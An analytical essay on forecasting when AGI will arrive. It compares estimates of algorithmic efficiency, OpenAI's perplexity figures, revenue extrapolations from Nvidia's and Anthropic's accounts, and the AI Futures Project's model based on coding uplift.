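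Leaders may also use more compute than they need. In the discussion under Scher's post, a critic argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model had made up for weak methods with huge amounts of compute, so any successor would look efficient. Scher removed both, and the median stayed at 16 while the weighted average fell to 44. The critic conceded the point but still objected that developers increasingly train for the tests, that some test questions may have leaked into the training data, and that newer models often use more compute when they answer. Even so, the critic thought an estimate of threefold was too low for catching up, and expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

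Claims of even larger gains are usually about catching up too. Magic, a small AI company, announced in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, an openly available model, with about a fiftieth of the compute and for roughly $500,000. It also says that with ten times more compute, it beat every openly available base model at predicting text. Magic is describing its own product, but if its claims are right, they show how quickly a small developer can catch up with published models. The leading companies keep their methods secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they had already found the same savings.

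Progress at the frontier could in principle be the faster of the two if extra compute brought almost no improvement there, because nearly all further progress would then have to come from better methods. The estimates so far give little reason to assume this. A forecaster of the first AGI should therefore prefer a rate like the sixfold one, though it is uncertain, to the 16-fold or 60-fold rates. The higher rates are more useful for estimating how soon others could copy an AGI once it existed.

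### What counts as algorithmic progress

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times more efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a gap. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain comes from better data. Developers now filter their training text heavily, pay experts to write more of it and generate some with other models. Another part may come from a few methods whose advantage grows with scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues.

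*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) goes further. Apart from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and one correction to how developers balanced model size against data, it credits core algorithms with less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. As a check, it considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Nanochat costs $73 to train, and GPT-2 cost about $43,000, a 600-fold drop in seven years. The essay suggests how this might break down:

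| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better core algorithms | 5 |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Excluding hardware gains, the cost falls 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Core algorithms alone account for only 1.26-fold a year. These factors are guesses that fit a known total, and the essay's author says they have no experience training language models. The example still shows that costs can fall much faster than algorithms improve.

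The essay also suggests that some company estimates may count the same gain twice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Suppose a company doubles its chips, but problems connecting them cut the share of capacity it can use from 60 to 40 per cent. Its engineers then fix the problems and restore the share to 60 per cent. Useful compute has doubled. But if the company records the fix as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and an outsider multiplies that by the doubling of chips, effective compute appears to have tripled.

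Whether efficiency gains come from algorithms or data may not matter to a forecaster who is only extending the past rate. It matters more if the forecaster expects AI to speed up research, because AI that writes better code won't necessarily produce better expert data.

Post-training makes algorithmic efficiency even harder to measure. It follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and includes rewarding the model for correct answers to hard problems. Developers publish very little about how much compute post-training takes, so most estimates capture its gains only in part. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced a gain of about tenfold on some tests of science and mathematics. But these models also use more compute on each answer, so some of the compute apparently saved in training is instead used when the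 model answers questions.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published an unusual record of its progress in pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers track their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen. Its logarithm, log-perplexity, is the prediction error in a scaling law. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measures it on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training.

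| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% |

The last column converts the published values on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

The figures are good evidence that pretraining at OpenAI improved a great deal in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though it says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He bases this on an analogy with mathematics, where OpenAI's models began to solve open problems one after another once the company moved to the model at 0.76. He has an unusually good view of the research, but the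 perplexity record doesn't test his forecast.

The record also doesn't give a rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency, because lower perplexity can come from more compute, better methods or better data, and OpenAI didn't publish the compute behind each model. Nobody knows the floor for this error either. Suppose that, as in the scaling law behind Epoch AI's Direct Approach, ten times more effective compute removes 30 per cent of the error above the floor. If the floor is 0.5, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 19 times more effective compute. If it is 0.65, the same step takes about 260 times more. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would have grown 125-fold in three years, and better methods would have contributed nothing in the first case and about a factor of two in the second.

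The record also leaves out much of what made models better, because perplexity doesn't measure gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity values despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Anyone forecasting from perplexity alone would have seen little progress while models were improving rapidly.

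Some of that flat stretch may be an artefact. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change can raise the error even if the model is no worse. Different tokenizers and test texts also make companies' figures hard to compare. Microsoft could report a comparable 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's test. Anthropic has published no such figures, though one commentator suspects they are in the unredacted version of a study of the company by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

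### A trend without a threshold

The main weakness of forecasting from algorithmic efficiency is that it provides no threshold for AGI. A forecaster can say that methods are a thousand times more efficient than in 2020, but can't tell whether that is enough for AGI without estimating how much compute AGI would have taken with 2020 methods. That estimate has to come from another source, most often a compute forecast. Measuring efficiency better improves estimates of effective compute but doesn't show how much AGI would require, so every objection to Cotra's anchors or to the Direct Approach applies here as well.

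Combining the two also leaves it uncertain how close AI already is to the threshold. If algorithmic efficiency has risen threefold a year since 2020, the largest training run of 2026 falls well short of Cotra's short-horizon anchor. If it has risen tenfold a year, the same run is equivalent to 3 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 methods, which exceeds both the short-horizon and the genome anchors. Anyone who accepts the faster rate has to explain why AI hasn't yet changed the world as the Industrial Revolution did. Either those anchors are too low, or gains measured on existing tests don't reduce the compute needed for AGI by the same factor.

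A capability scale can replace the compute threshold, but the forecaster must then decide which score amounts to AGI. Ho and colleagues admit that it is unclear what a score of 3 on their scale means. They try to make scores concrete by relating them to time horizons, and project that by October 2028 frontier models will manage tasks that take a skilled person about 17 weeks, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The forecaster must still decide what length of task would qualify a model as AGI.

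Perplexity has the same problem. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which value. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

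## The case for forecasting from revenue

People already pay for nearly all the work that AGI would do, so a forecaster who extrapolates AI revenue can compare the result with a known sum. If AI companies earned as much as employers now pay for every job a person can do at a computer, their systems would presumably be doing a large part of that work. Capability scores and log-perplexity can't be compared with a known sum in this way.

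Revenue is also harder to inflate than a test score. A developer can train a model on questions like those in a test, but it can't easily get thousands of firms to keep paying for a model that doesn't help them. A company could still inflate its revenue by selling below cost, but Anthropic doesn't seem to be doing this on a large scale. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September 2026, so customers paid nearly enough to cover all the company's operating costs, including research.

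Two forecasters have started from this argument and reached dates almost two decades apart.

### Two decades from Nvidia's revenue

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, an article for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) forecasts when AI will be able to do all remote work. He derives his threshold from wages. Workers receive about 60 per cent of US output, and Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated that jobs people can do from home account for 46 per cent of US wages, so wages for these jobs total about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so Erdil multiplies by four to get $30 trillion. He then lowers this to $20 trillion because remote jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

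He uses the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, which publishes its accounts every quarter and sells to large technology firms as well as AI companies. Nvidia sold about $100 billion of AI chips in 2024, and $20 trillion is 200 times that, or 7.6 doublings. If revenue keeps roughly doubling every year, it will reach $20 trillion in 7 to 8 years, or 2032 to 2033.

Erdil expects the growth rate to fall. Since early 2023 Nvidia had added about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter, so its percentage growth had been slowing. At that pace, $80 billion a year, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years. He considers this far too pessimistic and prefers a curve between this and constant percentage growth, with the growth rate falling by about 30 per cent each time revenue doubles. His median is about 20 years, and he gives a 30 per cent chance that AI will do all remote work within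 ten.

A mild slowdown doesn't lead to a wait of several decades, though he argues that any slowdown does. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate then falls by a fixed share with each doubling. If that share is 10 per cent, a 200-fold increase takes about 11 years. At 20 per cent it takes 18 years, and at 30 per cent more than 30. So the forecast depends heavily on how quickly growth slows, which a few years of Nvidia's accounts can't show.

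Erdil also supports his median with a calculation that doesn't use the revenue trend. If chips keep getting cheaper at their present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 FLOP in 20 years. At that price, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10^26 FLOP per second, roughly ten times his estimate for all human brains combined. He expects AI to need at least as much computation at first as the people it replaces. Yudkowsky's objection to Cotra's brain comparison applies to this one too.

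### Two years from Anthropic's revenue

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project put forward a much faster version in 2026. He offered it as an argument he takes seriously, without adopting it as his own forecast. It has two premises:

- Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years and reached $10 billion a year at the end of 2025. It may keep growing at that rate.
- When AGI arrives, the leading AI company will have revenue of between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.

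The formula for the wait then gives

log(100 / 10) / log(10) = 1 year for the lower threshold

log(10,000 / 10) / log(10) = 3 years for the upper one

AGI would therefore arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Larsen thinks the argument works for any reasonable definition of AGI, but he defines it as the point when AI research would slow down more if it lost its AI systems than if it lost its people. AI could reach that point long before it could do all remote work. He is more confident in the second premise than in the first. He expects growth to slow at some point but doesn't know when, and he can imagine it continuing until AGI.

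Larsen and Erdil disagree less about the revenue threshold than about the date it will be reached. If the leading company took half of all AI revenue, Larsen's upper threshold of $10 trillion would correspond to $20 trillion for the industry, the figure Erdil derives from wages. At Anthropic's growth rate, revenue would take only 3.3 years to grow from $10 billion to $20 trillion. Most of their disagreement about dates therefore comes from which company's revenue they extrapolate and how much they expect growth to slow.

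### How much revenue would mean AGI

A wage bill is a natural revenue threshold, but AI companies could automate all the work it pays for and still earn much less. Competition pushes the price of a service towards its cost, and AI may do a job for a small fraction of the wage. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of today's wages, AI companies would earn $2 trillion a year, a tenth of Erdil's threshold. Prices are already falling. According to Nolan, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million.

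Cheaper work can also raise revenue, because customers will buy more of it and pay for work that nobody would have hired a person to do. Nobody knows which effect will be larger. A tenfold error in the threshold would shift the date by 3.3 years at Nvidia's growth rate and by one year at Anthropic's.

Larsen justifies the upper threshold of $10 trillion differently, reasoning that if one company earned that much, the whole AI industry would probably earn between half and all of today's world output. World output was $118 trillion last year, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so $10 trillion is about 8 per cent of it. Larsen's estimate therefore requires the leading company to have a fairly small share of the industry. If it had half, the industry would earn about 17 per cent of world output, and it would be more plausible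 that AI still couldn't do many jobs.

Larsen's lower threshold, $100 billion, is harder to defend. One critic pointed out that Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year and Toyota about $330 billion, and neither is close to AGI. The comparison is a little unfair, since a retailer's revenue mostly goes to its suppliers and replaces spending at other shops. But $100 billion is less than a thousandth of world output, and Larsen didn't go lower because AGI within the year seemed unlikely. The early end of his range therefore reflects a prior opinion about the date, and the revenue data don't independently support it.

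### Whether the argument is circular

Critics accused Larsen's argument of assuming its conclusion. He expects Anthropic to reach $10 trillion in annual revenue because its revenue has been growing tenfold a year, and he also holds that no company could earn that much without AGI. Anyone who doubts that AGI will arrive by 2028 will therefore doubt that revenue will reach $10 trillion by then, and extrapolating the trend gives them no reason to change their mind. One critic parodied the argument by reasoning that a puppy that has doubled in size within weeks will outgrow the giant dog of a children's book, and so must be a mutant, because only a mutant could grow that large.

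Larsen replied that we know puppies stop growing because we have seen many of them do it, whereas AI could in principle do everything that people do in the economy, so its revenue has an obvious way to keep rising. Larsen argued that someone who rejects the conclusion should explain why growth will stop. The critic accepted that the puppy was a poor analogy but maintained that if revenue of $10 trillion requires AGI, it can't be more likely by 2028 than AGI is. A case for that revenue must therefore already include a case for AGI.

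The critic is right that Anthropic's record can't prove that the last and largest part of the growth will happen, because every dollar in it came from AI that fell short of AGI. Past revenue can still be evidence, because people who expect AGI soon and people who expect it late should predict different revenue in the meantime. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI by 2028 a 10 per cent chance. She thinks another year of tenfold growth has a 50 per cent chance if AGI is that close and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. If the growth happens, she should raise her probability of AGI by 2028 to 36 per cent.

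Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* found no company, in any industry or period, that had grown as fast as Anthropic from a comparable size without acquisitions. Google, one of the fastest earlier cases, grew from about $400 million to $6 billion in revenue between 2002 and 2005, or about 2.5-fold a year. Most young companies grow quickly after one successful product and then slow down. Continued growth at Anthropic's size suggests that better models keep opening new uses.

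### Trillions without AGI

Revenue could also reach the threshold without AGI. The world already spends very large sums on engineering, medical and legal expertise. An AI slightly better than today's might match the best specialists in some of these fields while remaining poor at others. Over a decade, it could spread through the economy and earn trillions. High revenue would then be evidence that AI was useful in many places, not that it could do nearly all cognitive work.

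A defender of the revenue method accepted this and narrowed the claim to the next few years. Today's models spread slowly because firms have to build products around them, reorganise their work and in many cases displace older competitors. Not enough of that could happen by 2029 for slightly improved versions of these models to earn one company $10 trillion. A system that could simply take over a professional's job would need much less preparation, so revenue on that scale by 2029 would be strong evidence of AGI.

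This answer is convincing, but it means that the significance of reaching the threshold depends on when it happens. Ten trillion dollars of revenue in 2029 would be much stronger evidence of AGI than the same sum in 2045. This is a bigger problem for a slow forecast than for a fast one. Over Erdil's two decades, firms would have plenty of time to reorganise around useful but limited AI, so revenue could reach $20 trillion while people still did many remote jobs. His threshold partly guards against this because it equals the full wage bill for remote work, but that safeguard would fail if much of the revenue came from new services instead of work that people do now.

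### Which revenue to count

A customer's payment can pass through several companies. For example, a firm pays Anthropic to use its Claude models, Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, and Amazon buys chips. Adding up the revenue of Anthropic, Amazon and the chip supplier would count some of the same money more than once, so a forecaster has to choose one point in the chain at which to measure revenue.

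Nvidia's revenue covers many buyers and comes from public accounts. But it is what other companies spend on chips, so it is almost the same series as compute spending. In 2024 those companies spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips, while Erdil puts the AI industry's revenue in early 2025 at probably a few tens of billions a year. Comparing Nvidia's revenue with the wages of remote workers therefore compares an investment with the value of finished work. If investors turned out to be wrong, Nvidia's sales could rise for years without AI taking over much work.

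Cloud providers' revenue is even harder to interpret, because they also rent computers for ordinary websites and databases. Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 39 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). Amazon doesn't disclose how much of this came from Anthropic. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing. As Ehsan notes, some of the money they invest comes back to them as cloud revenue, so outsiders can't tell how much of Anthropic's demand for computing would exist without the investment.

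AI companies' own revenue comes closest to measuring what users think the models are worth. It still leaves the choice of company, which makes a large difference:

| Series | Starting revenue | Yearly growth | Years to $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's AI chips | $100 billion (2024) | 2-fold | 6.6 |
| OpenAI | $20 billion (2025) | 3-fold | 5.7 |
| Anthropic | $10 billion (end of 2025) | 10-fold | 3.0 |

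A forecast based on Anthropic's revenue relies on the company that has recently grown fastest. Part of that growth may have come at the expense of competitors, and a company can't keep gaining market share once it has most of the market. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic partly avoids this problem. By You and Bye's figures, it rose 3.5-fold between the start of 2026 and August, which is equivalent to about six- to nine-fold growth a year. For forecasting AI in general, the combined series is better than any single company's, although its record is shorter.

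### What Anthropic's accounts show

Until recently, forecasters had to rely on revenue figures that AI companies announced or journalists obtained. That changed on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published its stock-market prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The annual figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash*. The quarterly figures come from an amended prospectus, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). First-quarter figures are the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures.

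| Period | Booked revenue | Growth on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4-fold |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 11.9-fold |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 2.4-fold |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 1.5-fold |

The annual figures are the most reliable, because US rules require an independent auditor to check a company's annual accounts before it lists its shares. In those figures, growth averaged 10.6-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, which supports Larsen's first premise well. Rijo points out that the accounts for 2026 are unaudited.

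Revenue growth has slowed during 2026, though the year as a whole will probably stay on the tenfold trend. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, the 2026 total will be about $50 billion, 10.9 times that of 2025. But revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter, and a year of growth at that rate would multiply it by only 4.6. Forecasters could therefore extrapolate either tenfold growth from the annual totals or much slower growth from the latest quarter.

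The run rate is more recent than booked revenue but less reliable. Anthropic multiplies the past 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, so a single busy month can raise the figure a lot. Axios reports that Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and passed $30 billion in April 2026. Ehsan reports $81 billion for 31 October, up from about $71 billion a month earlier.

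On Larsen's trend, which starts from $10 billion, Anthropic's revenue would have been $68 billion at the end of October. Its actual revenue was higher. If it grew at the third quarter's pace from then on, it would reach $10 trillion at the end of 2029, a year later than on Larsen's trend.

The two measures together suggest that growth slowed during the summer and then picked up in October. Annualized revenue for the third quarter was $68 billion, and the run rate at the end of September was only about 5 per cent higher. If revenue had grown steadily by 47 per cent over the quarter, the gap would have been about 20 per cent. The comparison is rough because Anthropic calculates the two figures differently.

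A forecaster should also use the same measure of revenue throughout, since a growing company's run rate at the end of a year is higher than its booked revenue for that year. If revenue grows steadily at tenfold a year, the run rate is about 2.6 times as high, and revenue booked over twelve months reaches any given threshold about five months after the run rate does.

According to Ehsan, Anthropic's prospectus warns that nobody has independently verified the run rate, that holidays can distort it, and that its growth will slow, possibly sharply. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that most revenue depends on how much customers use the models, and that the five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A few decisions by large firms could therefore change the trend noticeably. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its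 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. According to Mint, these probably include other AI developers who train their own models on Claude's answers. If revenue grows tenfold a year, excluding 7 per cent of it would delay the forecast date by only about 11 days.

The accounts also give a little evidence about whether revenue grows because models improve or because more people adopt them. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, which on the usual definition means existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year earlier. Total revenue grew about twelvefold over the same period, so most of the growth came from existing customers. This is consistent with models becoming useful for more tasks, but doesn't prove it, because use can also spread between teams within a firm.

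Investors don't seem to expect Larsen's upper path. Anthropic sold shares in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. A company with revenue of $10 trillion in 2028 would be worth $20 trillion at only twice its revenue. Even if the shares were worthless in every other case, their price would imply a less than 10 per cent chance of that outcome. This is weak evidence about AGI itself, because investors may be wrong about AI or may expect governments to take much of the profit.

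### Research may come before revenue

Revenue would give a late signal if AI took over AI research before most other work. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works, without waiting for other firms to buy it and reorganise around it, and this use produces no sales. The company may also keep its best model to itself for some time, for safety reasons or to stay ahead of competitors.

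Anthropic's prospectus suggests that this possibility is close. In the amended version, Rijo reports, the company warns that it may imminently reach a level of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The level is defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing its models' risks. Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Mint, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Code volume is a poor measure of research progress, and a company selling shares has reason to make its products sound powerful. But if the warning is accurate, the acceleration would begin while Anthropic's run rate was about 0.4 per cent of Erdil's threshold.

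Erdil doubts that AI will automate research so far ahead of other work. A researcher's job involves much more than writing code and reasoning about results, and he expects automating it to be about as hard as automating remote work in general. In that case AI would take over research and other remote work at around the same time, and revenue wouldn't lag far behind. He admits that his arguments on this point aren't very strong. In April 2025 he gave about a 10 per cent chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months in the following decade while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

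The wages of all remote workers are therefore the wrong threshold for a milestone such as the Superhuman AI Researcher, and a forecaster has to choose a lower one with much less to guide the choice. Revenue growth could even slow as that milestone approached, because chips that run automated research can't serve customers at the same time. A company that moved most of its computing to research would have less to sell just when its AI was improving fastest.

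## The case for combining the trends and measuring AI's effect on research directly

An AI company can find out how much AI speeds up its own staff well before the effect shows in its sales. The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts partly on this speedup. Its model uses compute and algorithms to project how fast AI improves. To estimate how good AI must be to reach a milestone, it uses METR's time horizon, revenue, and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies).

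The argument for combining the trends is that no single one provides everything a forecast needs. There is no obvious level of effective compute at which AGI would arrive. Anyone who extrapolates uplift or revenue over time alone assumes that whatever drove its growth will continue unchanged.

### How the model sets its threshold

The AI Futures Project released its current model in December 2025. *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, in good part because the group had come to expect less help from AI before then.

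In the model, the Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches a threshold. This threshold was originally based on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. Setting the threshold required estimating the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and then the effective compute that would produce it.

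By August 2026 the AI Futures Project thought this method had huge weaknesses. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will take less time than the last. Suppose AI can do 16-hour tasks and the threshold is 2,000 hours, about a working year. Reaching it would take seven doublings, or 28 months at four months each. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the wait falls to 21 months, and if each takes 20 per cent less, it falls to 16.

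At first, the project did not use revenue to set the threshold. Its main reservation is that revenue measures coding ability less directly than a time horizon does, since customers also pay for AI that does other work. In April 2026, a project member replied to readers under *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) that they thought a solid trend in uplift would be much better than METR's trend. They added that revenue might work too, for instance if income from AI coding seemed about to overtake the combined income of all software engineers. In August, the project added both uplift and revenue to the model. Each author now weights the three methods, and uplift gets the most weight.

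### Extrapolating coding uplift

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the project extrapolates uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. If this grows exponentially, the wait for an Automated Coder is:

months = doubling time × log2((threshold − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gave median estimates of 2 for present uplift, five months for the doubling time and 20 for the threshold. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

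His figure for present uplift is a compromise between widely differing estimates. A METR experiment found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR suspected this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 in an April 2026 survey. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, which probably implies a higher figure for coding alone.

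The doubling time depends more heavily on Anthropic's surveys. Staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, about seven months later, 4 with Mythos Preview. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. But Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term capability trend, so the project estimates when a model on the trend would have been as good, which lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, another of the project's authors, believed growth was slower.

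Two surveys are weak evidence of a trend, and these two aren't quite comparable. The earlier figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean. Staff may also exaggerate how much AI helps them. The project points out that this wouldn't change the doubling time much unless the exaggeration had grown significantly, but it could have grown if staff became more enthusiastic as the models improved.

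Changing one of Kokotajlo's estimates at a time shows how much each matters:

| Assumption | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Threshold of 32 | 25 |

The threshold of 32 is the median value that the full model implies. The project expects the true figure to be a little lower, because the full model doesn't account for using AI on coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people. Uncertainty about present uplift matters more, although a company could in principle measure that uplift now.

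A reader of the August post questioned whether any speed-up can show that a company would be willing to dismiss its programmers. Suppose AI does 95 per cent of the coding instantly and people do the remaining 5 per cent at their old speed. Uplift is then 20, but the company would still finish nothing without people. The full model handles this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100 per cent, so AI eventually masters every task. That is reasonable, but present uplift provides little evidence about when AI will master the hardest tasks.

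The full model also includes AI's contribution to speeding up algorithmic research, so growth accelerates as the Automated Coder approaches. Until August, the model assumed that people alone had produced the current rate of progress. If AI already contributes, that assumption underestimates the effective compute behind recent capability gains, and therefore the effective compute needed for future gains, which makes the forecast too early. The August version corrects this error.

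### Turning capability into revenue

For the revenue method, the project relates the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points:

future revenue = present revenue × 10^(gain in ECI / 15)

In August the project put ECI growth at 15 points a year, so the formula gives the same tenfold annual revenue growth as Larsen's argument. Unlike his extrapolation, it lets revenue growth vary with the pace of AI progress. Revenue would grow 4.6-fold a year if slower data-centre construction cut the ECI's annual gain to 10 points, and about 22-fold if AI sped up research and raised the gain to 20 points.

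The authors expected revenue growth to slow soon, so they adjusted the fit by setting the current growth rate at fivefold to sevenfold a year. If the ECI keeps rising by 15 points a year, a tenfold increase in revenue then corresponds to an ECI rise of about 18 to 21 points instead of 15.

This adjustment is a matter of judgement, though a defensible one, because the fit leaves out other factors that affect revenue, such as the share of its compute that a company uses to serve customers and the profit margin on that service. Even if those factors stayed constant, revenue might not keep growing exponentially with the ECI.

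The forecaster still has to guess how much revenue the leading company will have when it first develops an Automated Coder. If revenue grows five to seven times a year, a tenfold error in that guess moves the date by 14 to 17 months. A tenfold error in Kokotajlo's uplift threshold would also move it by about 17 months, but few people would defend a threshold of 200, whereas Larsen's plausible range for revenue at AGI spans a factor of 100.

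### Whether the methods agree independently

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same date for the Automated Coder. He had guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied, so the agreement made him somewhat more confident. He also saw support in a comparison with *AI 2027*, the project's April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. If progress continued at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

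The agreement is some evidence for the dates, since guesses about uplift and revenue needn't lead to the same one. If the dates had been a decade apart, at least one of the thresholds would have been badly wrong. But the methods are less independent than Kokotajlo suggests. All three use the same projection of effective compute, so an error in it shifts all the dates together. Brendan Halstead, another author, called the data behind the projection somewhat rough and noted that they hadn't changed since December 2025.

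The methods also share evidence. The project uses the capability trend to correct the doubling time of uplift and to project revenue. It relies on Anthropic for the uplift surveys and much of the revenue data. A better model affects all three measures, because it can complete longer tasks, help engineers more and attract more customers.

Judgement could have brought the dates even closer together. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time of uplift from 3.5 to five months, and the authors lowered revenue growth from tenfold to between five and seven times a year. Both changes give a later date for the Automated Coder. With the original doubling time, the simple uplift method would give 15 months instead of 21. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland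 saw the simple uplift model's results before he set his own parameters.

How much the agreement should raise confidence depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If each of three methods has a typical error of s years, and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the typical error of their average is:

s × √((1 + 2r) / 3)

If three methods each have a typical error of two years, averaging them reduces the error to 1.2 years when their errors are independent, but only to 1.8 years when the errors have a correlation of 0.7. Nobody knows the real correlation, but a high value is plausible because the methods share a projection and evidence.

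However, uplift and revenue don't always move together. The blog Second Thoughts points out that, by the project's own estimates, uplift had reached only 17 per cent of the level predicted in *AI 2027* when revenue had reached 80 per cent of its predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The two measures therefore provide some separate information, but this also means that any similarity between the dates they give depends a good deal on where the authors set the thresholds.

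Kokotajlo's co-authors were more cautious. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for data shortages and mistakes in the model. Halstead's result from the model was a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but he thought this was overconfident and lowered it to 60 per cent. Among other things, he worried that uplift might slow if AI's judgement and its willingness to do what people intend improved more slowly than its technical skill.

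### The November revision

On 10 November 2026 the project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. They define SAR roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028.

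The table below also includes Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland's earlier median as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| 16 August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | 50% before 2029 |
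| Before November 2026 | Lifland | SAR | Median about 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | All authors | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| 10 November 2026 | All authors | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

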